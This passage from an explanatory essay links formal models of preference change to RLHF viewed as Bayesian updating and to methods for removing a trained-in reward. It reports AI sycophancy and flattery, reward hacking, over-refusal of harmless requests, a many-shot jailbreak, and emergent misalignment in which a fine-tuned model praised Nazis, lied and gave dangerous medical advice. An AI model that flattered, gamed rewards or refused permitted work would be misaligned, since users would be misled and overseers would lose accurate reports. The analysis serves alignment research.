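which measures what $X$ would add if $A$ were already known. Generalised conditioning requires this quantity to be the same before and after the change for every $A_i$. Bradley proves that an agent whose conditional preferences stay fixed in this way, and whose preferences satisfy the axioms of Jeffrey's theory, must revise by these rules or be inconsistent.

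If only beliefs have changed, the possibilities should keep their desirabilities relative to one another. Each then shifts by the same amount:

$$w(A_i) = v(A_i) - k, \qquad k = \sum_i v(A_i)\,q(A_i) - v(T)$$

The number $k$ is how much better the world has turned out to be than the agent expected.

One of Bradley's examples is a guest with hay fever whose host may serve lunch outside. The guest likes eating outside only when there is little pollen. Say that the host is as likely to serve lunch outside as inside, whatever the pollen count, and that the guest gives low pollen a probability of 25%. These desirabilities then average out to 0:

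| | Low pollen | High pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch outside | 10 | −6 |
| Lunch inside | 2 | 2 |

Lunch outside has a desirability of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 6 = −2, and lunch inside has 2. A forecast then raises the probability of low pollen to 75%. Low pollen had a desirability of 6 and high pollen −2, so $k$ is 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 2 = 4. The new desirability of lunch outside is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 6 − 4 = 2, and that of lunch inside is 2 − 4 = −2. The guest now prefers lunch outside, but its conditional desirabilities are still 4 given low pollen and −4 given high pollen.

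If the forecast turns out to be for another town, the guest can divide the odds of low pollen by 9, the factor by which the forecast raised them, and apply the same formulas again. This brings the desirabilities back to −2 and 2. Bradley notes that generalised conditioning, like Jeffrey's rule, is reversible as long as every $A_i$ keeps a nonzero probability.

Conditional attitudes do not always stay fixed. Bradley's examples include discovering the effects of alcohol by drinking it and discovering a snake in the house by standing on it. In both cases, the experience changes more of the person's attitudes than the fact learned would justify. The smoker's conditional preferences also changed. Before she gave up, she would have chosen to smoke supposing it was harmless, and afterwards she would not. A change in her beliefs about harm can't explain that.

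### Undoing a change in taste

Generalised conditioning can also represent a change in taste, because nothing in the formulas forces $w(A_i)$ to depend on new beliefs. Bradley's later *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* compares it with two narrower models that hold fundamental desires fixed. When beliefs stay the same, as Grüne-Yanoff (2011) shows in *Preference change and conservatism*, the rule for desirabilities simplifies to

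$$w(X) = v(X) + \sum_i \big[w(A_i) - v(A_i)\big]\,p(A_i \mid X)$$

Suppose a shopper is equally likely to come home with either of two brands of mustard, and the desirability of brand A then falls by 5 while that of brand B rises by 5. A shop where the shopper would get brand A 80% of the time and brand B otherwise becomes less desirable by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, so the change in the shopper's basic preference between the brands has also changed an instrumental preference, the one for the shop.

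Someone who knows the size of the shift can reverse it by adding 5 to brand A and subtracting 5 from brand B. These shifts add up like log-odds, so reversing one leaves any later ones in place. As with losses in generalised Bayesian updating, subtraction can undo a change to a basic preference if somebody has kept a record of it.

But the shopper has no reason to carry out the reversal. When the forecast turned out to be for another town, it stopped being a reason to expect low pollen. It is hard to think of a discovery that would undermine a taste in mustard in the same way. The shopper might learn that a hypnotist had caused the change and want it undone, but that would be a further preference about where tastes should come from. Learning about the hypnotist wouldn't show that brand B was worth less than the shopper had thought.

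Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's result that any change from one pair of probability and desirability functions to another counts as generalised conditioning on some set of possibilities. The smoker's change qualifies if the possibilities distinguish smoking from not smoking. This makes the model very general, but it also means that a successful fit is no sign that the agent had a reason for the change or responded to evidence.

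Where there is no evidence to withdraw, it might still be possible to withdraw a reason. Dietrich and List (2011) reject the standard assumption that rational agents never really change their preferences. *Preference Change* describes their theory, in which preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate the agent. A student may prefer medicine to physics because a great professor teaches it, and then prefer physics once only the amount of mathematics matters to her. If the professor starts to matter again, she will prefer medicine again, because the way she weighs the properties hasn't changed. This restores a basic preference without deleting a fact. But the theory doesn't explain how the weighing itself could change, and that may be what changed in a person who comes to love mathematics after years of avoiding it.

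### Revising and contracting preferences

Sven Ove Hansson proposed another approach in 1995, modelled on AGM belief revision. It works with comparisons such as "A is better than B" and needs neither probabilities nor degrees of desirability. Hansson distinguished four kinds of change. The agent acquires a preference in revision and loses one in contraction. The set of alternatives grows in addition and shrinks in subtraction.

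Hansson represents the agent's state by a set of possible rankings. The agent holds a preference only if every ranking in the set includes it. This allows for unsettled states. For example, a reader may know that she prefers one of two novels to a third but have forgotten which of the two it is. It also gives contraction a clear meaning, since an agent can give up a preference without acquiring the opposite one if some rankings in the set include the original preference and others don't.

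Revision should change as little as possible. Grüne-Yanoff's example is a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and who then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three new rankings are consistent with this:

| New ranking, best first | Pairwise preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

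Hansson's method rules out the last ranking because it reverses more preferences than necessary. It leaves a tie between the other two unless the agent supplies a priority index, which marks the alternatives whose rankings should change first.

Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, define minimal contraction by counting. A minimal contraction removes the smallest number of preferences that stops the unwanted one from following by transitivity. In their example, Alice ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. To give up her preference for apples over bananas, she also has to break two chains, one through pears and one through oranges. In general, giving up a strict preference for $B$ over $A$ costs

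$$1 + \text{the number of alternatives ranked between } A \text{ and } B$$

so Alice must drop three of her six preferences. She could stop preferring anything to bananas, or she could stop preferring apples to anything. The count is the same, although if the change came from news about the health benefits of bananas, it would make more sense to drop the comparisons that involve bananas.

Unlike AGM contraction, this operation does not satisfy recovery. If Alice stops preferring anything to bananas and then decides that she prefers apples to them again, she does not regain her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas. Her preference set contains only comparisons, so it has no counterpart to the conditional sentence that restored the belief that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter.

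Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm that contracts by one preference in time proportional to the number of alternatives. Contracting by several preferences at once is NP-hard, so no algorithm can always find the smallest change in polynomial time unless P = NP. An agent could quickly carry out the contractions one at a time, but by the same result this can't always give the smallest overall change. Alechina and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for a special case, roughly when the order of the contractions makes no difference. Deleting evidence from an exact posterior doesn't require a search for the best set of things to remove, because the likelihoods to divide out are given.

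### Grüne-Yanoff's criticisms of the Bayesian model

Grüne-Yanoff makes four criticisms of Bradley's model, all about changes that start with a single comparison. The first is that the model is unrealistic because it requires new desirabilities for every option as an input. Someone who reverses their preference between two of the 23 dishes on a lunch menu does not start with new desirabilities for all 23. The model therefore also neglects an important mechanism, how one reversed preference affects the others.

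The third criticism is that the model ignores relevant information about the agent's existing preferences. It has no measure of similarity between old and new desirabilities, so it gives the diner no reason to avoid the ranking that reverses everything. It also can't represent some differences between agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose two agents prefer A to B and B to C, but only the second has compared A with C, and prefers A. Both come to prefer C to B, and then B to A. The first agent can reverse just those two preferences, while the second must also give up its preference for A over C. They need different revisions because they started with different commitments, as Abe and Bob did with their different belief bases.

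Grüne-Yanoff's last criticism is that adding a similarity measure to the model may produce bad advice. One measure counts how many alternatives receive a new desirability. If an agent has to rank the third of four options above the first, moving the first to the bottom changes only one desirability, so the revision is minimal by this measure. But it reverses three pairwise preferences, when reversing two would have been enough. Another measure adds up the differences in desirability, but it doesn't distinguish between the diner's three new rankings when the values are equally spaced.

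The argument depends on conservatism, the principle that an agent may keep a preference until there is a good enough reason to drop it. Grüne-Yanoff defends it by arguing that changing preferences takes effort, that old preferences store the results of past reasoning, and that plans and personal identity need some stability. But if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants have the same chef, an agent who turns against one has a reason to turn against the other, so the complete reversal may be right. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that Hansson's model does not handle such reasons easily either.

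A Bayesian could answer that the diner's problem is underspecified. If a wonderful Chinese meal raised Chinese food to the top, Afghan food should stay above Bangladeshi. If a terrible Afghan meal sent Afghan food to the bottom, Bangladeshi food should stay above Chinese. The statement "I now prefer Chinese to Afghan" doesn't specify which of these happened, and a Bayesian update requires that information. This answers the objection about ambiguity fairly well, but it doesn't explain what an agent who knows only the new comparison should do.

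Recent work narrows the disagreement for changes that begin with evidence. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) proves that when an agent learns that an event has occurred, minimal change and Bayesian conditioning lead to the same preferences if the agent protects its conditional preferences and its preferences between options whose outcome is certain. An agent that protects some unconditional preferences instead may reach different ones. Conditioning is therefore conservative about conditional preferences, but not necessarily about unconditional ones. For agents whose beliefs are too imprecise for a single probability function, *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026) finds that the standard Bayesian rule can remove preferences that a minimal change would keep, which gives some support to Grüne-Yanoff's side. Both results concern learning about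 events, so neither explains how a pure change of taste should affect an agent's other preferences.

### Whether a desire is a belief about the good

A basic preference could have evidence if wanting something amounted to believing it good. David Hume's followers deny this. On the Humean view, desires supply the motivation and beliefs only direct it, so no belief about what is good necessarily brings a desire with it. David Lewis set out to defend this view in 1988 and again in 1996 by refuting a rival thesis that he called Desire as Belief:

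$$V(A) = P(\text{Å})$$

Here Å is the proposition that $A$ is good, and desirability runs from 0 to 1. The thesis requires a rational agent to desire $A$ exactly as strongly as it believes $A$ is good.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) reconstructs Lewis's simplest argument, from the 1996 paper. Lewis assumes Invariance, the principle that learning $A$ does not change how desirable $A$ is. If the thesis holds both before and after the agent learns $A$, then learning $A$ can't change the probability of Å either. So $A$ and Å must be independent, and must remain so whatever else the agent learns.

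Ordinary conditioning breaks this independence. Let $A$ be "I help the stranger" and Å be "helping the stranger is good", and suppose they are independent, each with a probability of 1/2. The agent then learns that at least one of them is true. Three of the four combinations remain, all equally probable, and Å is true in two of them, so its probability rises to 2/3, but its probability given $A$ is still 1/2. Desire as Belief now requires the agent to desire $A$ to degree 2/3, and to degree 1/2 after learning $A$. Invariance rules out that drop, so an agent who accepts Invariance and updates by conditioning can't always satisfy Desire as Belief.

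*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* mainly replies that Invariance is false in Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used. In that theory, as a proposition becomes certain, its desirability approaches that of a logical truth, because it is no longer news. In the lunch example, the desirability of low pollen fell from 6 to 2 when its probability rose from 25% to 75%, and at certainty it would have been 0. Lewis's 1988 argument used a weaker form of Invariance, limited to maximally specific propositions, but the paper shows that this form also conflicts with Jeffrey's theory.

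Rejecting Invariance does not save the simple thesis, because the paper separately refutes every version with only two levels of goodness. Two other theses are consistent with Bayesian decision theory as long as the contents of propositions about value are not fixed. One is John Broome's Desire as Expectation, which ties desire to the expected amount of goodness. The other is a version of Desire as Belief with many levels of goodness.

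*Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis* (2013) offers another reply. It argues that Lewis's reasoning applies equally to his own principal principle, which requires beliefs to match known objective chances. That principle can also fail after Jeffrey conditioning, so anyone who still keeps it needs some other reason to reject Desire as Belief.

### Evidence for a basic value

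Suppose an agent wants people to be pleased for its own sake, and that Desire as Expectation is correct. The agent thinks it equally probable that pleasing people has a goodness of 0, 3 or 6, so the expected goodness is 3. A trusted teacher then praises people who please others. If the probabilities of this praise under the three hypotheses are in the ratio 1:2:3, the probabilities of the hypotheses become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the expected goodness rises to 4. If the teacher was joking, dividing out the same likelihoods returns the expected goodness to 3. In this example, the agent has evidence about a basic value, and deleting that evidence works just as it does for a factual belief.

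The ratio 1:2:3 is hard to justify. If goodness is objective, the agent needs some account of how the teacher's praise depends on it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that "good" could instead mean "would satisfy the agent's considered desires". Likelihoods are then much easier to find, because the agent can try pleasing people and see whether it is satisfied. But this evidence only supports a belief about what the agent wants. The considered desires themselves are still not based on evidence, so deletion would correct the agent's estimate of its desires without changing the desires. The shifting contents of value propositions may be a problem on either reading, because a stored likelihood is useful only if it still refers to the proposition the agent now believes.

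On a strict Humean view, nothing the teacher says could be evidence for the basic desire. The teacher's praise could still cause that desire. What the agent would have wanted without the praise is then a question about the agent's causal history, and the answer need not match any posterior.

Michael Smith, a less strict Humean, allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, even though they are separate states and an agent can have one without the other. If so, the agent ought to want to please people less once it discovers that the teacher was joking. But deletion changes only the belief, so an agent that isn't fully rational may stop believing that pleasing people is good and still want to do it.

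## Reward treated as evidence

Philosophers dispute whether an agent can have evidence for its own desires, but it can have evidence about someone else's. Anyone who watches a reviewer praise one weak draft after another has reason to think that the reviewer wants to please people. This is a factual belief, and it could be wrong. Some researchers interpret reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update in which the reward is the evidence. Under that interpretation, deleting evidence would change the trained model's behaviour, not just an observer's opinion of it.

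### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, the scores it tries to maximise, from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. In the Bayesian version, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the observer starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on the agent's behaviour by Bayes' rule.

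The likelihood requires a model of how rewards lead to actions. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The agent is then more likely to pick better actions, but sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose the reviewer wants either to please authors, so that praise is worth 1 and criticism 0, or to help them improve, so that the values are reversed. A reviewer who wants to please then praises a weak draft 73% of the time, and one who wants improvement does so 27% of the time. Each piece of praise multiplies the odds that the reviewer wants to please by $e$, or about 2.7, so three take even odds to about 20 to 1. If somebody else turns out to have written one of the reviews, dividing by 2.7 brings the odds down to 7.4 to 1, which is what the other two reviews support, but the reviewer's own goals stay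 the same throughout.

### Goals and errors

This calculation takes the link between goals and behaviour for granted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe the agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes, and it turns any reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

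For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that leads from one to the other. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly therefore can't rule out a single reward function. In probabilistic terms, the likelihood is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and it is undefined until the observer supplies $P(p)$, a prior over planners.

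Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations of behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. In one, the agent wants nothing and follows its policy regardless. In another, it wants to do exactly what it does at each moment. In a third, it wants the opposite of everything it does and always chooses the worst option. Any explanation that fits the behaviour already determines the policy, so a short extra program can turn it into one of these. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also produces an about equally simple explanation with the opposite goals.

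Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what agents probably want or what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from observation alone.

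Deletion can't supply these assumptions either. Suppose the observer also considers a reviewer who wants authors to improve but is systematically bad at choosing, and so praises weak drafts 73% of the time, as often as a competent reviewer who wants to please. If the observer initially thinks the first reviewer is one-ninth as probable as the second, the ratio will still be one-ninth after three instances of praise, and after deleting any of them. The deletion is exact, but the praise was never evidence for one explanation over the other. Similarly, when a model gives up correct answers under pushback, a developer can't tell from any number of transcripts whether it wants to please the user or wrongly trusts the user's judgement without assuming something about how the model makes decisions.

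Developers have an advantage over someone who observes people because they know how they trained the model. If training reliably turned rewards into behaviour by a known formula, they could use that formula to infer the rewards from the behaviour.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that a language model gives reply $x$ to some prompt, and $r(x)$ the reward for that reply. Training that maximised only the expected reward would put all the probability on the highest-scoring replies. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, the model before reinforcement learning:

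$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from $\pi_0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is an average of log-ratios, so the two terms combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator doesn't sum to one over all replies. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives a proper distribution,

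$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar proof.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model $\pi_0$ is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference over the distributions the network can represent.

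### Removing one reward

If the reward is a sum, $r = r_1 + r_2$, the exponential splits into two factors, so dividing by one of them removes that reward:

$$\pi_1(x) \propto \frac{\pi_{1+2}(x)}{e^{r_2(x)/\beta}}$$

This is the generalised deletion rule of Montcho and colleagues, with the reward as a negative loss and $1/\beta$ as the learning rate.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a model can reply to a weak draft in three ways. Training rewards both helpfulness and flattery:

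| Reply | Before training | Helpfulness reward | Flattery reward | Trained on both | Flattery divided out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Flattering | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Refusing | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Training on both multiplies the three starting probabilities by $e$, $e^3$ and 1, which gives weights of 1.36, 6.03 and 0.20 before rescaling. Dividing the flattering reply's weight by $e^2$ reduces it to 0.82. Training on helpfulness alone gives the same three weights, so it would have produced exactly the policy in the final column.

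The model still flatters 34% of the time, slightly more than before training, because the helpfulness reward favours the flattering and honest replies equally. Division has only restored the original model's odds of flattery against honesty, which were 3 to 5.

A developer might instead want flattery to be no more common than it was before training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes aiming for the policy closest to the trained optimum that agrees with the user no more often than the base model does. This is equivalent to training with an added penalty on agreement. Applying the same limit to flattery in the three-reply example would give probabilities of 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09, and would require a penalty of about 2.2 on the flattering reply instead of 2. As in contraction, the developer specifies the result, and that determines the size of the subtraction. The method requires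 a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

### Whether the reward is evidence

In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues try to identify what the evidence is evidence of. They introduce a variable $\mathcal{O}$ that equals 1 when the model is optimal, and define

$$p(\mathcal{O} = 1 \mid x) = e^{r(x)}$$

$e^{r(x)}$ is a probability only if the reward $r(x)$ is never positive. In the paper's example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so $e^{r(x)}$ is the probability that the text is inoffensive, which people could check against their own judgements of the text.

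Most rewards have no such meaning. The total rewards in the three-reply example are 1, 3 and 0. Subtracting 3 from each makes them −2, 0 and −3 without changing the trained policy, and the replies are then "optimal" with probabilities of 14%, 100% and 5%. Subtracting 4 instead gives 5%, 37% and 2%, and also leaves the policy unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine these probabilities. The developer stipulates that $\mathcal{O} = 1$, and nobody observes it.

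Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, works out what it would take for the update to be literally Bayesian. A single joint distribution over replies, contexts and signals must be fixed in advance, and the optimum must equal the conditional distribution given the signal. In a one-step case like the three replies, the reward must then be

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{P(x \mid z)}{P(x)} + \text{constant}$$

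where $z$ is the signal. The reward measures how much more probable the signal makes each reply, so nobody is free to choose it independently. Ortega describes the agent's payoffs in this case as "informational rather than free primitives independent of beliefs". Developers do choose rewards freely, according to what they want the model to do, and Ortega calls updates outside the special case only "posterior-like".

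The distinction affects what could justify a deletion. The doctor withdraws a report because it concerned the wrong baby, but a developer can decide to stop rewarding flattery without discovering that anything was false. Dividing out that reward is therefore more like the shopper reversing a taste in mustard.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ordinary evidence at an earlier stage, when developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. The ratings are evidence about people's preferences, and the reward model can be wrong about them. Deleting forged ratings corrects that mistake, but a policy already trained on the faulty reward doesn't change until someone retrains it or divides out the difference. Unless desires are beliefs about the good, the ratings are also not evidence for whatever values the policy has acquired, since the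 reward may simply have reinforced some behaviour.

### Finding the reward to subtract

Division requires the values of $r_2$ and $\beta$, which a developer may not have. The formula for the optimum offers a way around this, because it can be rearranged to give

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

The ratio of a trained model's probabilities to the original ones therefore encodes the reward it was trained on, up to a constant for each prompt. A model trained only on the flattery reward would give the three replies probabilities of 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. Dividing the probabilities from the policy trained on both rewards by this model's ratios to $\pi_0$, then rescaling them to sum to 1, again yields 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08. The developer doesn't need to know the reward or $\beta$, as long as both training runs started from the same model and used the same $\beta$.

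Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, estimate the reward when no such model exists. They train a network to pick out the trained model's response from among several responses by the original model. The network's scores estimate the log-ratio, and so the reward. For models trained on five known reward models, the rank correlation between estimated and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89.

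To isolate the unwanted part of the estimated reward, Beigi and colleagues split the reward into features that add up to the total. They then use labelled examples of reward hacking, responses that score well without being good, to find the features responsible. This takes perhaps 100 to 500 examples, and they acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. The method therefore doesn't help much with a disposition that nobody has noticed.

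Their repairs consist of further training on the estimated reward. One version rewards only the clean part, $r_c$, and penalises departures from the model that already has the problem. If $r_h$ is the hacking part and $\beta$ is unchanged, the optimum is

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{(2r_c(x) + r_h(x))/\beta}$$

The new training leaves the hacking term in place and counts the clean reward twice. In the three-reply example, this would raise flattery from 79% to 81%. Another version also subtracts $r_h$ during the new training. Subtracting it at full strength cancels the hacking term, but the clean reward still counts twice. An exact deletion would use $-r_h$ as the only reward.

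Both versions worked better in practice than this example suggests. On a model that refused 23.4% of harmless requests, the first reduced refusals to 10.8% and the second to 8.2%. Doubling the clean reward can reduce hacked replies if they are also less helpful, but the flattering reply in the example is not less helpful. Beigi and colleagues compared their repairs with other remedies, such as stronger KL penalties, but not with the target of deletion, a model trained from the start without the hacking reward. Their results therefore show that the unwanted behaviour decreased, but not that the repairs reached that target.

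Reward terms may also be hard to correct one at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that mitigating a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere. It tests a penalty on long responses by measuring sycophancy as well as length.

### Combining policies after training

If rewards add up inside a trained model, it should also be possible to predict the result of training on several rewards from models trained on one reward each. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested this with the formula

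$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the model trained on reward $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of that reward. Setting a weight to zero leaves the reward out. They trained copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20 simple properties of text, such as readability and diversity of vocabulary. They then compared their combinations with models actually trained on the combined rewards.

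How well the prediction worked depended on the training method. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the prediction was closer to the trained model than the original model was for all 32 combinations. With DPO, which trains on a fixed set of response pairs, this was true for only 13 of 32. Hamidieh and colleagues had to enlarge the predicted change for both methods because the training recipes discarded the scale of the rewards. A developer who subtracted a reward at its nominal size would have the same problem.

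The GRPO models also varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards that produced them. If every model had reached its optimum, its log-ratios would equal its reward divided by $\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt, so the two counts should be roughly equal. The gap suggests that training on different rewards produced some of the same changes. Dividing out the effects of one reward could then remove changes that another reward would also have produced.

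Even perfectly trained policies don't combine exactly when a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, give an example with two policies and replies of two tokens. Both policies choose the first token A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. After A they agree on the second token, but after B each gives 90% to a different one. Combining complete replies with equal weights lowers B's probability to 1/2 because of that disagreement. Combining the policies token by token leaves it at 5/8, because they agree on the first token. Division has the same problem, since the right correction to the first token depends on everything that could follow it.

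Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a remedy that generates several complete replies and chooses among them by an accept-or-reject rule. On small problems, the first such step removed about 70–95% of the error. But when a reply repeats the two-token example many times, the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the reply's length.

A developer could also keep the rewards separate from the beginning. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each reward has its own branch of the model, and another branch learns every kind of failure so that the developer can divide out its influence. The developer can change the branches' weights without retraining. This resembles the medical expert system that stored each finding as a separate message, but the separation is incomplete because each branch has only a short learned prefix of its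 own, and training on any of the positive rewards also updates the parameters that all the branches share. Setting one reward's weight to zero would leave its effect on those shared parameters in place.

### How far training stops from the optimum

Suppose training on helpfulness and flattery stops halfway to the optimum in log-odds, so the three replies have probabilities 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08. Dividing the flattering reply's probability by the full $e^2$ and renormalizing reduces it to 15%, half its original 30%. Training on helpfulness alone would have left it at 30% or higher. Full division therefore subtracts more than training added, as it does with a tempered posterior.

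Real training seems to fall short of the optimum, which earns the highest possible reward for its distance from the original model. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that another training method earned more reward than standard RLHF at almost every distance, so standard RLHF can't have been at the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. A model whose training was stopped early has no obvious value of $\beta$ to use in the division.

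In earlier RLHF experiments, the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian account doesn't yet explain why.

The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that in this case, if $\beta$ is small, training will drift towards a few acceptable outputs and lose most of the original model's variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the reward objective itself, which the KL penalty opposes. If the probability of an honest reply has fallen practically to zero, division can't reliably restore it, just as it couldn't restore a refuted hypothesis.

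Hamidieh and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may not use a KL penalty. The prior then drops out of the objective, and deletion may no longer have a unique target. In the three-reply example, training on helpfulness alone would make the honest and flattering replies equally good, so any mixture of the two would be optimal. How often the model flattered would depend on where training started and how it proceeded.

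## Values as beliefs about the assistant's character

According to the persona selection model, a language model's values belong to a character, and training changes the network's estimate of what that character is like. This puts the language model in roughly the position of a novelist. If she rereads her early chapters and decides that her hero is vain, not shy, he will act vainly in the next one, because he does only what she writes. Her change of mind changes the hero, whereas an observer can change their mind about a reviewer's goals without changing the reviewer.

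The subtraction model is most plausible if values are beliefs about the assistant's character. An estimate of someone's preferences can be supported by evidence, even if a preference itself cannot. In Anscombe's example of a detective following a shopper, the network's estimate would correspond to the detective's record of the purchases, not the shopper's list. But correcting this record would also change the purchases, because the network uses it to generate the character's next action. It also makes sense to withdraw evidence about a character, just as viewers of a television series can disregard an episode that its producers have disowned.

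During training, this belief is about what kind of writer would have produced the training replies. Once people use the finished model, though, the model writes the replies itself, so there is no independent character for the belief to match.

### How training episodes select a character

Marks and colleagues use "the Assistant" to mean the character whose lines a model writes in a dialogue with a user. A model that has only been pretrained can play this character. In 2021, researchers got one to do so by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant into the prompt, which the model then continued in the same style. According to the persona selection model, post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, does something similar by changing the weights.

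Pretraining supplies a distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. A post-training episode consists of a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. It raises the probability of the personas that would have given that reply to that prompt and lowers the probability of the others. Written as Bayes' rule, this is

$$p(h \mid \text{episodes}) \propto p(h)\prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

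where $h$ is a hypothesis about the Assistant. The outcome is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it further. Marks and colleagues explain one way of breaking a model's safety training like this: a prompt that shows the Assistant complying with harmful requests many times over is overwhelming evidence that it complies with everything. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) stresses that on this view post-training moves weight towards the helpful assistant without eliminating the other personas. Deleting the evidence for a malicious Assistant would therefore return that persona to its earlier weight, which may be small but isn't zero.

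Evidence about a character can also come from descriptions. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although the training data contained no demonstrations of it. A developer who wanted to delete the evidence that an assistant flatters might therefore have to find articles about flattering chatbots as well as transcripts of flattery.

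### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the model comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the original researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. When asked about other subjects, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

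One of the two control datasets paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control matters more because its replies were identical to the harmful ones, so the effect apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

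According to Marks and colleagues, this is what we should expect if training is evidence about a character, because someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. They give a similar explanation for why a model trained to use archaic bird names then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states.

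Insecure code can be evidence of both carelessness and malice, so training on it can make the Assistant more likely to be malicious even if most insecure code comes from careless programmers. Suppose the Assistant is initially competent with probability 89%, careless with 10% and malicious with 1%, and that each of five episodes of bad code is three times as probable if it is careless or malicious as if it is competent. After all five, the probability of carelessness rises to 88% and that of malice to 9%. A more serious objection is that the theory could have explained the model becoming merely careless just as easily. The bird names are a better test, since it is much easier to say in advance who uses nineteenth-century names.

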